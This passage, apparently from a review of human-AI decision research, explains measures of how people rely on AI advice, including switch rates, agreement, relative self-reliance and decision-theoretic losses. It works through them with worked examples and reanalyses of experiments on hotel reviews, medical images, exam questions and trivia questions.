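Some switches in a sequential design are changes of mind that would have happened without any advice. Suppose people would have switched to the AI's answer without seeing it in 10 per cent of the 38 disagreements in the example. Then about 4 of the 23 switches had nothing to do with the AI. The advice changed 19 of the remaining 34 answers, which lowers the switch rate from 61 to 56 per cent.

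Answers that the AI confirmed give a rough idea of how often this happens. The radiologists in the sequential group changed only five of more than 9,000 such answers. The true rate is probably higher, because people have less reason to reconsider an answer that has just been confirmed than one they have heard nothing about.

A group that answers twice without advice would give a better estimate, but groups without AI often answer only once. The experiment with trainee teachers included a group without AI, but *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* warns against treating the difference between that group and those who judged before seeing the AI's recommendations as the effect of the AI, because the two groups followed different review procedures.

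## How is good reliance told apart from mere agreement?

Suppose Anna and Ben answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with the same AI. As in the earlier example, each is right on 70 questions before seeing advice, the AI is right on 80, and both initially disagree with it on the same 38. Each then switches to the AI's answer on 23 of those 38, so both have an agreement rate of 85 per cent and a switch rate of 61 per cent.

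But they switch on different questions. The AI is right in 24 of the disagreements and wrong in 14. Anna adopts its answer in 18 of the 24 and 5 of the 14, and ends with a score of 83. Ben adopts it in 12 of the 24 and 11 of the 14, and ends with 71, only one point more than he would have scored alone. Researchers can see this difference only if they take account of who was right in each disagreement.

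### Eight ways a trial can turn out

The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Researchers label them in three ways, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. The last two columns show how many of Anna's and Ben's questions fall into each combination.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Anna | Ben |
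|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 | 12 |
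| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 5 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 | 3 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance | 56 | 56 |

In the traditional view, people should follow right advice and reject wrong advice in their final answers, whatever they thought beforehand. The AI gives wrong advice on 20 questions, and Anna's final answer matches it on 11 of them, so her over-reliance rate is 55 per cent. Ben's rate is 85 per cent. Calculating these rates doesn't require an initial answer, so researchers can do it in a concurrent design.

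However, Anna had already given the same wrong answer as the AI on 6 of her 11 questions. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) argues that it makes a moral difference whether AI advice leads someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. Like the switch rate, the paper's appropriateness view therefore leaves out the four combinations in which the judge and the AI agree from the start. The paper doubts that "reliance" is the right word even if the judge then abandons the shared answer.

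Federico Cabitza and his co-authors devised the dominance view, which keeps all eight combinations. In their labels, the noun describes what the person did and the adjective describes whether it helped. "Over-reliance" means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, so it can be beneficial, whereas in the other two views it is always an error. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from different papers therefore needs to check which view each paper uses.

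Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, a paper that Cabitza co-wrote, use these combinations to measure whether people change their minds for better or worse:

dominance orientation = (changes to a right answer − changes to a wrong answer) ÷ all changes

Anna's score is (18 − 5) ÷ 23, or 0.57. Ben's is 0.04, because his good and bad changes almost cancel out.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The traditional view is more common in the earlier studies.

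### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn their four remaining combinations into two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where only the judge was right

Anna's relative AI reliance is 75 per cent (18 of 24) and her relative self-reliance is 64 per cent (9 of 14). Ben's rates are 50 and 21 per cent.

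Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be read together. Someone who switches in every disagreement scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Someone who switches in a random 60 per cent of disagreements should score about 60 and 40. The two rates add up to about 100 per cent whenever a person's choices don't depend on whether the advice is right. Anna's add up to 139, so she can tell right advice from wrong to some extent. Ben's add up to only 71, because he accepts wrong advice more readily than right advice.

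Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged in a sequential design whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. The AI was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. They did not tell participants how accurate it was.

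| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting raised relative AI reliance (p = 0.05) but did not significantly change relative self-reliance (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people accept correct advice without simply making them follow the AI more. They also take the relative self-reliance of 71.9 per cent as evidence that people who saw only the advice could tell when it was wrong.

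The second conclusion does not follow. The people who saw only the advice switched in 29.6 per cent of cases when it was right and 28.1 per cent when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. They refused most of the wrong advice because they refused most advice. With highlighting, the figures were 38.9 and 30.5 per cent. This gap of about 8 points supports the first conclusion, as does the larger improvement in accuracy with highlighting (p = 0.02), but the benefit was small.

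Each of the two rates also uses even fewer answers than the switch rate, because they split the disagreements between them. Schemmer's participants each received eight wrong recommendations and had an initial accuracy of about 55 per cent, so only about four questions per person would have counted towards relative self-reliance. With four questions, one decision changes a person's rate by 25 percentage points. Campagner and colleagues make a similar objection and prefer measures that divide by the total number of questions.

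A good pair of rates does not guarantee a good result, because the result also depends on how many cases each rate applies to. Schemmer and colleagues therefore propose a separate test of whether reliance is appropriate. The person with advice must do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Anna passes, since her 83 with advice is higher than her 70 alone and the AI's 80, but Ben fails. Neither group in the hotel-review experiment passed.

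### Can a reasonable decision count as over-reliance?

When researchers calculate these rates, they know which recommendations were wrong, but participants did not know this when they decided. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* argues that judging each case by its outcome can therefore make a sensible decision look like a mistake.

Suppose Anna knows that the AI is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements but has no way to tell which ones. She should switch to the AI's answer every time, which would give her a score of 80. Judged by outcome, she would have over-relied on the AI 14 times and her relative self-reliance would be zero, even though any other policy would have a lower expected score.

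Judging by outcome can also suggest the wrong remedy. Ben would have scored 80 instead of 71 by copying every recommendation, so following the AI more could have helped him. But in the traditional view, 17 of his 29 errors count as over-reliance, which suggests he should follow it less. The paper finds the same contradiction in published research. People with advice often do worse than the AI alone, which implies they follow it too little, yet most of their lost accuracy comes from accepting its mistakes.

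The paper instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and must choose one. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker chooses the AI's answer. People who choose it more often over-rely on the AI, and people who choose it less often under-rely on it.

A person can also follow the AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases. To separate the two problems, the paper adds a second ideal decision-maker, who has to switch exactly as often as the real person but picks the best cases for it:

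reliance loss = ideal score − ideal score at the person's own switch rate

discrimination loss = ideal score at the person's own switch rate − the person's score

If the questions contained enough information to show who was right in every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker would switch in 24 cases and score 94. Anna and Ben each switch in only 23, which limits them to 93, so each loses one point by following the AI slightly too rarely. Anna loses another 10 points by following it in the wrong cases, and Ben loses another 22. Telling them to change how much they trust the AI could gain each of them only one point, so it would be more useful to show them when it tends to fail.

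The paper divides both losses by the most anyone could gain from combining the two sets of answers, which here is 14 points (94 minus the AI's 80). Anna's discrimination loss is then 0.71 and Ben's is 1.57. Dividing the losses this way makes experiments with different scoring systems easier to compare.

In practice, nobody knows the ideal score exactly. When every question is a different text, researchers cannot count how often the AI is right on questions just like it. The paper calculates an upper limit by assuming the ideal decision-maker could have known the observed outcomes. It then calculates a more cautious figure by grouping similar questions and assuming the ideal decision-maker knows only how often the AI and the person are right in each group. Both methods led to the same main conclusions.

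One of the paper's reanalyses uses a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered four-option questions from the American law school admission test. They received advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, with either no explanation or one of three kinds. In all four groups, people with advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

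The reanalysis confirmed that all four groups followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the lost score was discrimination loss, as with Anna and Ben. An explanation that only lowered people's general trust in the AI would therefore have helped little. The paper suggests telling people where the AI tends to succeed and fail, instead of only how it reached its answer.

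The AI was far more accurate than the participants on Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, and the ideal decision-maker scored only slightly higher than the AI alone. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people can correct an AI.

The framework does not suit numerical estimates, where people often compromise, because its ideal decision-maker can only choose between the two existing answers. Discrimination loss also does not separate errors in judging the AI's chances of being right from errors in judging one's own.

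### How much the agreement rate says about accuracy

Separating the two losses requires data on how people answer without advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses only the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy, all of which a concurrent design provides.

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one, so each rejection corrects a mistake if the AI was wrong and creates one if it was right. The AI answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly, and Anna and Ben each reject its answer on 15. Each of them would score 80 + 15 = 95 if the AI was wrong on all 15, and 80 − 15 = 65 if it was right on all of them. With this AI, the accuracy of people who agree 85 per cent of the time can therefore range from 65 to 95 per cent.

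If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time and people follow it 70 per cent of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. To reach 100 per cent, they must accept all the right advice and reject all the wrong advice, so their agreement rate must equal the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore describe an agreement rate above the AI's accuracy as over-reliance and one below it as under-reliance.

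By this definition, Anna over-relies on the AI, because she agrees with it on 85 per cent of questions and it is right on 80 per cent. In the decision-theoretic framework she slightly under-relies on it, since she switches 23 times and the ideal is 24. The difference comes from the six questions on which her first answer and the AI's were both wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues' perfect judge would reject the AI's answer on those questions too, but the framework's ideal decision-maker has no right answer to choose.

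Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate how accurate people would be if they followed right and wrong advice equally often:

expected accuracy = agreement rate × AI's accuracy + (1 − agreement rate) × (1 − AI's accuracy)

For an agreement rate of 85 per cent and an AI accuracy of 80 per cent, this gives 71 per cent, which is Ben's score. His final answer matches the AI's on 85 per cent of the questions it gets right and the same share of those it gets wrong. His initial answers show that he did worse than chance at choosing when to switch. If he had picked his 23 switches at random from the 38 disagreements, he could have expected a score of about 76, five points higher. His agreement rate and accuracy alone would suggest only that he could not tell good advice from bad.

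When Schoeffer and colleagues applied their method to earlier experiments, higher agreement with the AI did not go with better use of its advice. In a study of static and interactive explanations, people who saw static ones agreed with the AI in 85.9 per cent of cases, although it was right in about 67 per cent. Their own decisions were right in 61.5 per cent of cases, slightly below the 62.5 per cent that the formula predicts for people who cannot tell good advice from bad. They rejected right advice in 10.0 per cent of all cases and wrong advice in 4.1 per cent.

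In a study of explanations and fairness, people who saw no explanations agreed with an AI that was 57.1 per cent accurate only 59.6 per cent of the time. They were right in 59.5 per cent of cases, about 8 points above the formula's prediction of 51.4 per cent. Measured by agreement alone, people in the first study relied on their AI far more, but people in this study made better use of theirs, even though it was less accurate.

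A person can outperform the AI through luck rather than good judgment, especially in a short experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows seven of ten recommendations at random, from an AI that is right on seven, has an 18 per cent chance of beating it. With 100 questions and an AI of 60 per cent accuracy, someone who follows 95 recommendations at random still has a 31 per cent chance, because they reject only five and beat the AI if at least three of those were wrong.

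Separating the amount of reliance from its quality also helps explain the mixed results on asking people for an initial answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which Fogliato and two colleagues had found no clear difference between asking for an initial answer and not asking. People who answered first came closer to relying on the AI the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Schoeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in an image-classification experiment, where asking for an initial answer brought agreement closer to the AI's accuracy but made people less accurate. An initial answer may therefore reduce excessive agreement without helping people recognise the AI's mistakes.

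### Similar agreement, different influence

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four sequential experiments in which medical professionals made diagnoses with an AI's advice. To see how much the advice changed agreement, they calculated an influence index:

influence index = agreement of final answers with the AI − agreement of initial answers with the AI

They first adjust both terms for chance agreement, so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

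| Task | Participants | Agreement rate | Matches in which both were wrong | Answers changed | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 11% | 8% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 21 | 79% | 27% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 4% | 24% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 9% | 6% | 0.00 |

Agreement was highest for the endoscopy videos, but the advice had only about half as much influence there as it did on the X-rays. Agreement rates were almost the same in the X-ray and MRI experiments, but the advice made no overall difference to agreement on the MRI scans. The radiologists who read those scans were 79 per cent accurate on their own and the AI was 80 per cent accurate, so much of their agreement with it was probably coincidental.

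The influence index measures how far people moved towards the AI, whether or not they should have. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, Anna and Ben both go from an adjusted agreement of 0.24 to 0.70, so both have an index of 0.46. To judge whether the influence was good, researchers also have to check whether the answers changed for better or worse. The X-ray advice changed more answers than the ECG advice, but the ECG changes were more often for the better, with a dominance orientation of 0.71 compared with 0.39 for the X-ray changes.

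These comparisons are uncertain. The X-ray experiment had only seven participants, who judged twelve images each. In the endoscopy experiment, participants watched every clip a second time with the AI's markings on it, so some may have changed their diagnosis because they saw the clip again.

Campagner and colleagues also include the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out, where the judge and the AI agree from the start. They count reliance in these cases as appropriate if the judge becomes more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. The MRI radiologists scored lowest on this measure, with appropriate reliance in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 46 to 52 per cent in the other experiments. But a radiologist who is already certain of a correct diagnosis cannot become more confident when the AI confirms it, and the measure counts that case as a failure. A low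 score may therefore reflect doctors who were already certain and correct, as well as doctors who ignored good advice.

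## What does agreement mean when participants cannot answer on their own?

The measures of appropriate reliance compare the AI's answer with one that the judge could have given alone, but sometimes the judge can only guess. Someone who has never heard of Port Royal, a Jamaican city that sank into the sea in 1692, can still click "yes" or "no" when asked whether people can scuba dive there. Such guessing is probably common in research on AI advice, since Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used novices. Agreement is hardest to interpret when participants are guessing, because they may follow the AI simply for lack of a better idea.

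### Why a guesser should follow almost any AI

If judges weigh their trust in the AI against their self-confidence, someone who can only guess on yes-or-no questions should follow the AI on every question as long as they think it is right more than half the time. Their agreement rate would be 100 per cent whether they believed the AI was right 55 per cent of the time or 99 per cent of the time.

When a question has more options, even less trust is enough to justify copying the AI's answer. Suppose a student who knows no physics sees a question with four options and thinks the AI's answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right. To the student, each of the other three options then has a 20 per cent chance, so the student should copy the AI's answer despite thinking it is probably wrong.

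If participants who can only guess already follow the AI on nearly every question, their agreement rate has little room to rise. Suppose a new display raises their trust from 60 to 90 per cent, but agreement stays at 100 per cent. Researchers may wrongly conclude that the display did not affect trust.

Real participants do not follow this rule strictly. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, people did no better than chance on their own, yet those who saw the model's predictions with highlighted words still rejected about 21 per cent of the predictions. Some people may follow an AI on 70 per cent of questions because they think it is right 70 per cent of the time. Their agreement would then reflect their trust. But if the AI were that accurate, a guesser who did this would expect to be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), instead of the 70 per cent they could get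 by always following it.

A participant who can only guess may reject the AI's answer on a hunch. The disagreement is then weak evidence of how carefully they judged the advice or what they think of the AI in general.

Asking for an initial answer does not solve the problem. The switch rate normally measures how often judges abandon their own opinion for the advice, but a guesser has no opinion to abandon and loses nothing by switching. A guesser who always follows the AI has a switch rate of 100 per cent, the same as an expert who always gives up well-founded answers. Counting only initial disagreements, as He and colleagues do for appropriate reliance, does not help either, because if the initial answers are random, so is the set of questions that count as disagreements.

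A harder task may also lead people to follow an AI more, even if the AI is worse at it. In *Guided By AI* (2024), an experiment on exploring data with AI suggestions, participants used the suggestions slightly more often on a hard task (57 per cent of the time) than on an easy one (50 per cent), although the AI was less accurate on the hard task.

### How measures of appropriate reliance misjudge a guesser

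Suppose a guesser answers 100 yes-or-no questions, half of them correctly by luck, and then sees advice from an AI that is right on 60. If the guesses have nothing to do with the AI's errors, the questions divide up like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess right | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Guess wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Like Anna when she has no way to tell who is right, the guesser does best to adopt every recommendation, which gives a score of 60. Their relative self-reliance is then zero, because they abandon all 20 lucky guesses. Policies that score worse look better on this measure:

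| What the guesser does | Expected score | Agreement rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 60 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Switches in a random half of disagreements | 55 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Never switches | 50 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The two rates add up to 100 per cent in every row, as they should for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, but the total does not show which policy is sensible. Someone who prefers a balanced pair of rates would choose the middle row and lose five points.

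Other definitions of over-reliance have the same problem. In the traditional view, the guesser who always follows the AI over-relies on it in all 40 cases where it is wrong. By Schoeffer and his co-authors' standard, the guesser's agreement rate should equal the AI's accuracy, so the guesser should agree on 60 questions instead of 100. But a guesser has to choose the 40 rejections at random, which lowers the expected score from 60 to 52. Schemmer and his co-authors' test requires scoring higher than the AI alone, which a guesser can do only by luck.

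*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* treats the guesser more fairly. If nothing in the questions shows which recommendations are wrong, its ideal decision-maker also follows the AI every time and scores 60, so the guesser loses no points by doing the same. The framework measures mistakes by the points lost, partly because of an extreme case in which neither the person's answers nor the AI's contain any information. Every level of reliance then has about the same expected score, so calling one of them appropriate would be misleading.

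The framework assumes that people can make their own predictions, so it was not designed for guessers. It divides the lost points by the possible gain from combining a person's answers with the AI's, and for a guesser that gain is zero. If the questions contain useful information, as a physics problem does for a physicist, the ideal decision-maker will use it. The guesser then has a discrimination loss from not knowing physics rather than from carelessness with the AI's advice.

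Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, wants researchers to separate people who were already weak at a task from people whom the AI misled. On questions the AI gets wrong, Liu compares people's accuracy before and after the advice. In the art and dermatology data that Liu reanalyses, people answered only about 51 per cent of these questions correctly before seeing any advice, so a researcher who looked only at final answers might blame the AI for errors that people had already made.

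Even this comparison can be misleading when a participant is guessing. In the example, the guesser's accuracy falls from 50 per cent to zero on the 40 questions that the AI gets wrong, but rises from 50 to 100 per cent on the other 60. The guesser loses 20 right answers and gains 30. This supports Liu's argument that researchers should report how people do with right advice as well as with wrong advice.

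### Exam questions that few participants could answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave people exam questions that they mostly could not answer. The four-option questions came from MMLU, a collection ranging from high-school to professional level. In earlier research, crowdworkers without specialist knowledge had answered about 35 per cent of similar questions correctly, while guessing would give 25 per cent.

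The 200 participants each saw 40 questions, along with an answer and an explanation for each from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, language models that newer ones have since surpassed. Participants first estimated how likely the model's answer was to be right, then chose an answer themselves. The researchers had picked questions to cover a wide range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only about half the time.

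| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 52% | 47% |
| Accuracy of participants who saw its answers | 51% | 45% |

Participants chose the model's answer in 82 per cent of cases. In the other 18 per cent, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39 per cent of the time. Because these cases were a minority, choosing a different answer lowered overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

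The figures also suggest that participants had some idea of when the model was wrong and what the right answer might be, but not enough to do better than the model. The model was wrong on 61 per cent of the questions where they rejected its answer, but on only about 48 per cent of those where they accepted it. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent if they had picked at random from the other three options.

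In another part of the study, the researchers varied how confident the explanations sounded by beginning them with a statement that the model was sure, only somewhat sure, or not sure of its answer. They then looked only at the cases where this wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In these cases, participants' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations, but the participants' own answers were no more accurate.

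Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to participants' lack of independent knowledge. On a yes-or-no question, someone who learns that the AI is probably wrong also learns what the right answer probably is. On a question with four options, they still have to choose among the other three, and the AI's answer may still be more likely to be right than any of them. People can therefore become better at judging an AI without answering more accurately.

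### Questions that most people get wrong

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used questions that most people cannot answer, to imitate someone who asks an AI for information they lack. The researchers wrote 32 questions, each with two possible answers, based on surprising facts from two National Geographic Kids books. Fifty people answered these without help, and the researchers kept the 12 questions that fewer than half of them got right. One was whether more people have been to the surface of the moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench (the answer is the trench).

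In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight of the questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared with real language models. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one answer came on its own, one with an explanation, one with links to three sources, and one with both. The researchers randomly matched these eight types of response to the questions. Participants gave only one answer to each question, after reading Theta's response. They were not supposed to search the internet themselves, and they never learned whether they or Theta had been right.

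Kim and colleagues used agreement as their main measure of reliance. When Theta gave a bare answer, participants agreed 67.2 per cent of the time if it was right and 78.2 per cent if it was wrong, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). If agreement measured trust, people would seem to have trusted Theta more when it was wrong. The researchers suggest a simpler explanation, that the wrong answers seemed more plausible because of how they had chosen the questions.

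People who guess on a two-option question should be right half the time. If most people get such a question wrong, they probably have a mistaken belief. For example, someone who has heard a lot about the moon landings but little about deep-sea diving will tend to answer "the moon", and will agree with any AI that says the same.

The first test with 50 people is not enough to show that participants were misinformed, because a question can get a low score by chance. If all 50 people guess, there is a 44 per cent chance that fewer than half will be right. But in the main experiment, participants answered faster and were more confident in their answers when a bare answer from Theta was wrong than when it was right (confidence was 4.92 compared with 4.55 on a seven-point scale). This would make sense if the wrong answers matched what many of them already believed.

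Some of the "right" answers are also debatable. The researchers counted "yes" as the right answer to whether our eyes have more than a million moving parts, although Theta's explanation for that answer includes the caveat that the individual components may not be moving parts. One participant, apparently responding to this answer, wrote that a million "sounds astronomical to be honest", which is a hunch but not an unreasonable one.

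### Separating influence from coincidence

To find out how much Theta affected people's answers, we can compare how often they gave an answer when Theta recommended it with how often they gave it when Theta recommended the alternative. Participants gave the right answer 67.2 per cent of the time when Theta's bare answer recommended it, but only 21.8 per cent of the time when Theta recommended the wrong one. The difference, 45.4 percentage points, is the influence of Theta's answer. On questions with two options, it can be calculated directly from the two agreement rates:

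influence = agreement when the AI is right + agreement when the AI is wrong − 100

The influence is 0 if people ignore the AI and 100 if they always follow it. The agreement rates in the table below come from Kim and colleagues, who did not calculate influence. The last two columns are new calculations from those rates.

| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Influence | Participants' overall accuracy |
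|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45 points | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 61 points | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 42 points | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 57 points | 51.5% |

If the answers are independent, each influence figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. An explanation therefore clearly increased Theta's influence, but the difference between a bare answer and one with sources could easily be due to chance.

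Influence measures how far a recommendation moves people's answers, whether or not they become more accurate. With sources, people followed Theta's right answers more often and its wrong answers less often. Accuracy rose by 8 points, but Theta's influence changed little because the two effects largely cancelled out.

The calculation works because Theta was equally likely to recommend the right or the wrong answer to any question. Someone who ignored Theta and was right 40 per cent of the time would agree with it on 40 per cent of the questions it got right and 60 per cent of those it got wrong, which averages 50 per cent. The average is the same for any level of unaided accuracy, so coincidental agreement is 50 per cent even though nobody knows how participants would have answered alone.

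The same figures can explain why people agreed more with wrong answers. Suppose participants followed right and wrong bare answers equally often, and otherwise answered as they would have alone. The share who followed Theta then equals the influence, about 45 in every 100, and the other 55 answered on their own.

Each of the eight types of response appeared once per participant, so there were 308 bare answers of each kind. Participants disagreed with about 101 of the right ones and 67 of the wrong ones, so they were right in 67 of these 168 disagreements, or 40 per cent. If the assumption holds, this is also the accuracy of everyone who did not follow Theta. Out of 100 people, the result would look like this:

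| | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed Theta | 45 | 45 |
| Did not follow Theta but gave the same answer | 22 | 33 |
| Did not follow Theta and gave the other answer | 33 | 22 |
| Total agreement | 67 | 78 |

The whole difference between 67 and 78 comes from people who did not follow Theta. More of them believed the wrong answer, so more of them matched Theta when it was wrong. Explaining the difference does not require assuming that anyone trusted Theta's wrong answers more than its right ones.

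Kim and colleagues describe agreement with wrong answers as over-reliance. However, if participants had copied every bare answer, they would have been right 50 per cent of the time instead of 44.5. Following the AI more often would have helped them because it was more accurate than their own beliefs about these questions.

### Did people follow right and wrong answers equally often?

The influence figures do not depend on this assumption, because the researchers chose at random which answer Theta recommended. But the estimate that people who did not follow Theta were right 40 per cent of the time does, and other combinations fit the data equally well. For example, participants who had no beliefs about the questions and would have been right 50 per cent of the time alone would produce the same agreement rates if they followed 34 per cent of Theta's right answers and 56 per cent of its wrong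 ones. This could happen if the wrong answers sounded more convincing once people had read them.

The evidence from confidence and speed cannot show whether the assumption is sound, since people may feel sure of an answer either because they already believed it or because it sounds plausible when they see it. Researchers could find out by having a new group answer the 12 questions without Theta. The assumption would be sound on average if this group were right about 40 per cent of the time, but wrong if they were right half the time. The 50 people who tested the questions are not ideal for this comparison, because the researchers chose questions that those people had done badly on. A new group would probably do somewhat better.

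The assumption is even less plausible when Theta gave sources or an explanation, because people could use these to check the answer. Forty-five participants wrote in a questionnaire after the experiment that they had answered differently from Theta when its answer conflicted with the sources. They were presumably more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones. For answers with sources, the same calculation suggests that people who did not follow Theta were right 54 per cent of the time, but this figure reflects both what they believed beforehand and what they learned from the sources.

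Other comments in the questionnaire suggest that people often had little basis for judging answers that came without explanations. One participant wrote, "Without being able to verify info, my gut was my best answer." Another 28 wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no explanation. The researchers had removed explanations at random, so whether an answer had one was unrelated to whether it was right. Agreement with an unexplained answer therefore depended partly on people's hunches and partly on how they felt about missing explanations.

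### When the AI contradicts itself

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 questions to 604 people, none of whom used language models more than twice a week. Theta was again right half the time, and every answer came with an explanation but no sources. This time, half of the explanations contradicted themselves, equally often for right and wrong answers. In one, Theta wrote that people could dive at Port Royal and then that the government had completely banned diving in the area.

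Agreement with Theta was 70.7 per cent when it was right and 79.7 per cent when it was wrong. The earlier experiment showed the same pattern, though here the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have held inaccurate beliefs beforehand.

The calculation from the previous experiment gives an influence of about 50 points here, and an accuracy of 41 per cent for people who did not follow Theta. The paper reports accuracy separately using another statistical model, which gives an influence of 43 points and an accuracy of 43 per cent. Both accuracy estimates are close to the earlier 40 per cent. Both experiments used the same 12 questions, so this supports the idea that those questions mislead people, but it provides little evidence about other difficult questions.

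Contradictions had a much larger effect than whether Theta was right:

| Theta's explanation | Agreement | Influence (calculated from agreement) | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 85.2% | 70 points | 45.1% |
| Contradictory | 62.3% | 25 points | 44.9% |

Few people seem to have let Theta decide their answer when it contradicted itself, since its influence was only 25 points. The agreement rate was higher, at 62.3 per cent, because people who ignored Theta would still have matched it half the time.

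Participants noticed that something was wrong and acted on it, but their accuracy did not improve because contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers. People who rejected contradictory responses therefore rejected right advice as often as wrong advice. In the earlier experiment, three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Noticing contradictions did help people in that experiment, where agreement with wrong answers was 69.7 per cent when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. That comparison is less reliable because the contradictory explanations covered only three questions, which may have differed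 from the others in other ways.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied how public messages affect people's view of language models. Before the questions, participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. In an earlier experiment with 470 other people, those who saw the tool video rated their trust in language models' output at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for those who saw the companion video. But in the later experiment, people who saw these two videos agreed with Theta about equally often, 74 and 77 per cent of the time.

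This would be expected if people who do not know the answers follow an AI whether they trust it a little or a lot. The evidence is only indirect, because the trust ratings came from different people nine months earlier and concerned language models in general. The videos did affect agreement when Theta contradicted itself. People who had seen the machine video agreed with its contradictory responses 57 per cent of the time, and their agreement dropped significantly more between consistent and contradictory responses than it did among people who had seen no video.

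### What difficult questions are good for

People often ask an AI about things they do not know. An experiment that used only questions people could answer would leave out much of ordinary chatbot use, including the situations in which a wrong answer is hardest to notice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to tasks that people know more about, but results from those tasks may also not apply to questions people cannot answer on their own.

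Agreement can still show what changes people's behaviour, even when its level is hard to interpret. The experiments randomly varied the type of response, so people's prior beliefs should be about the same, on average, for bare answers and answers with explanations. The rise in influence from 45 to 61 points is therefore good evidence that explanations made people follow Theta more often. It does not show that they trusted Theta more, because an explanation can also teach people about the subject.

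The ceiling on agreement does not always matter in practice. Contradictions lowered agreement with Theta by 23 percentage points, so the measure can detect a large decrease. An increase is harder to detect when agreement is already above 80 per cent.

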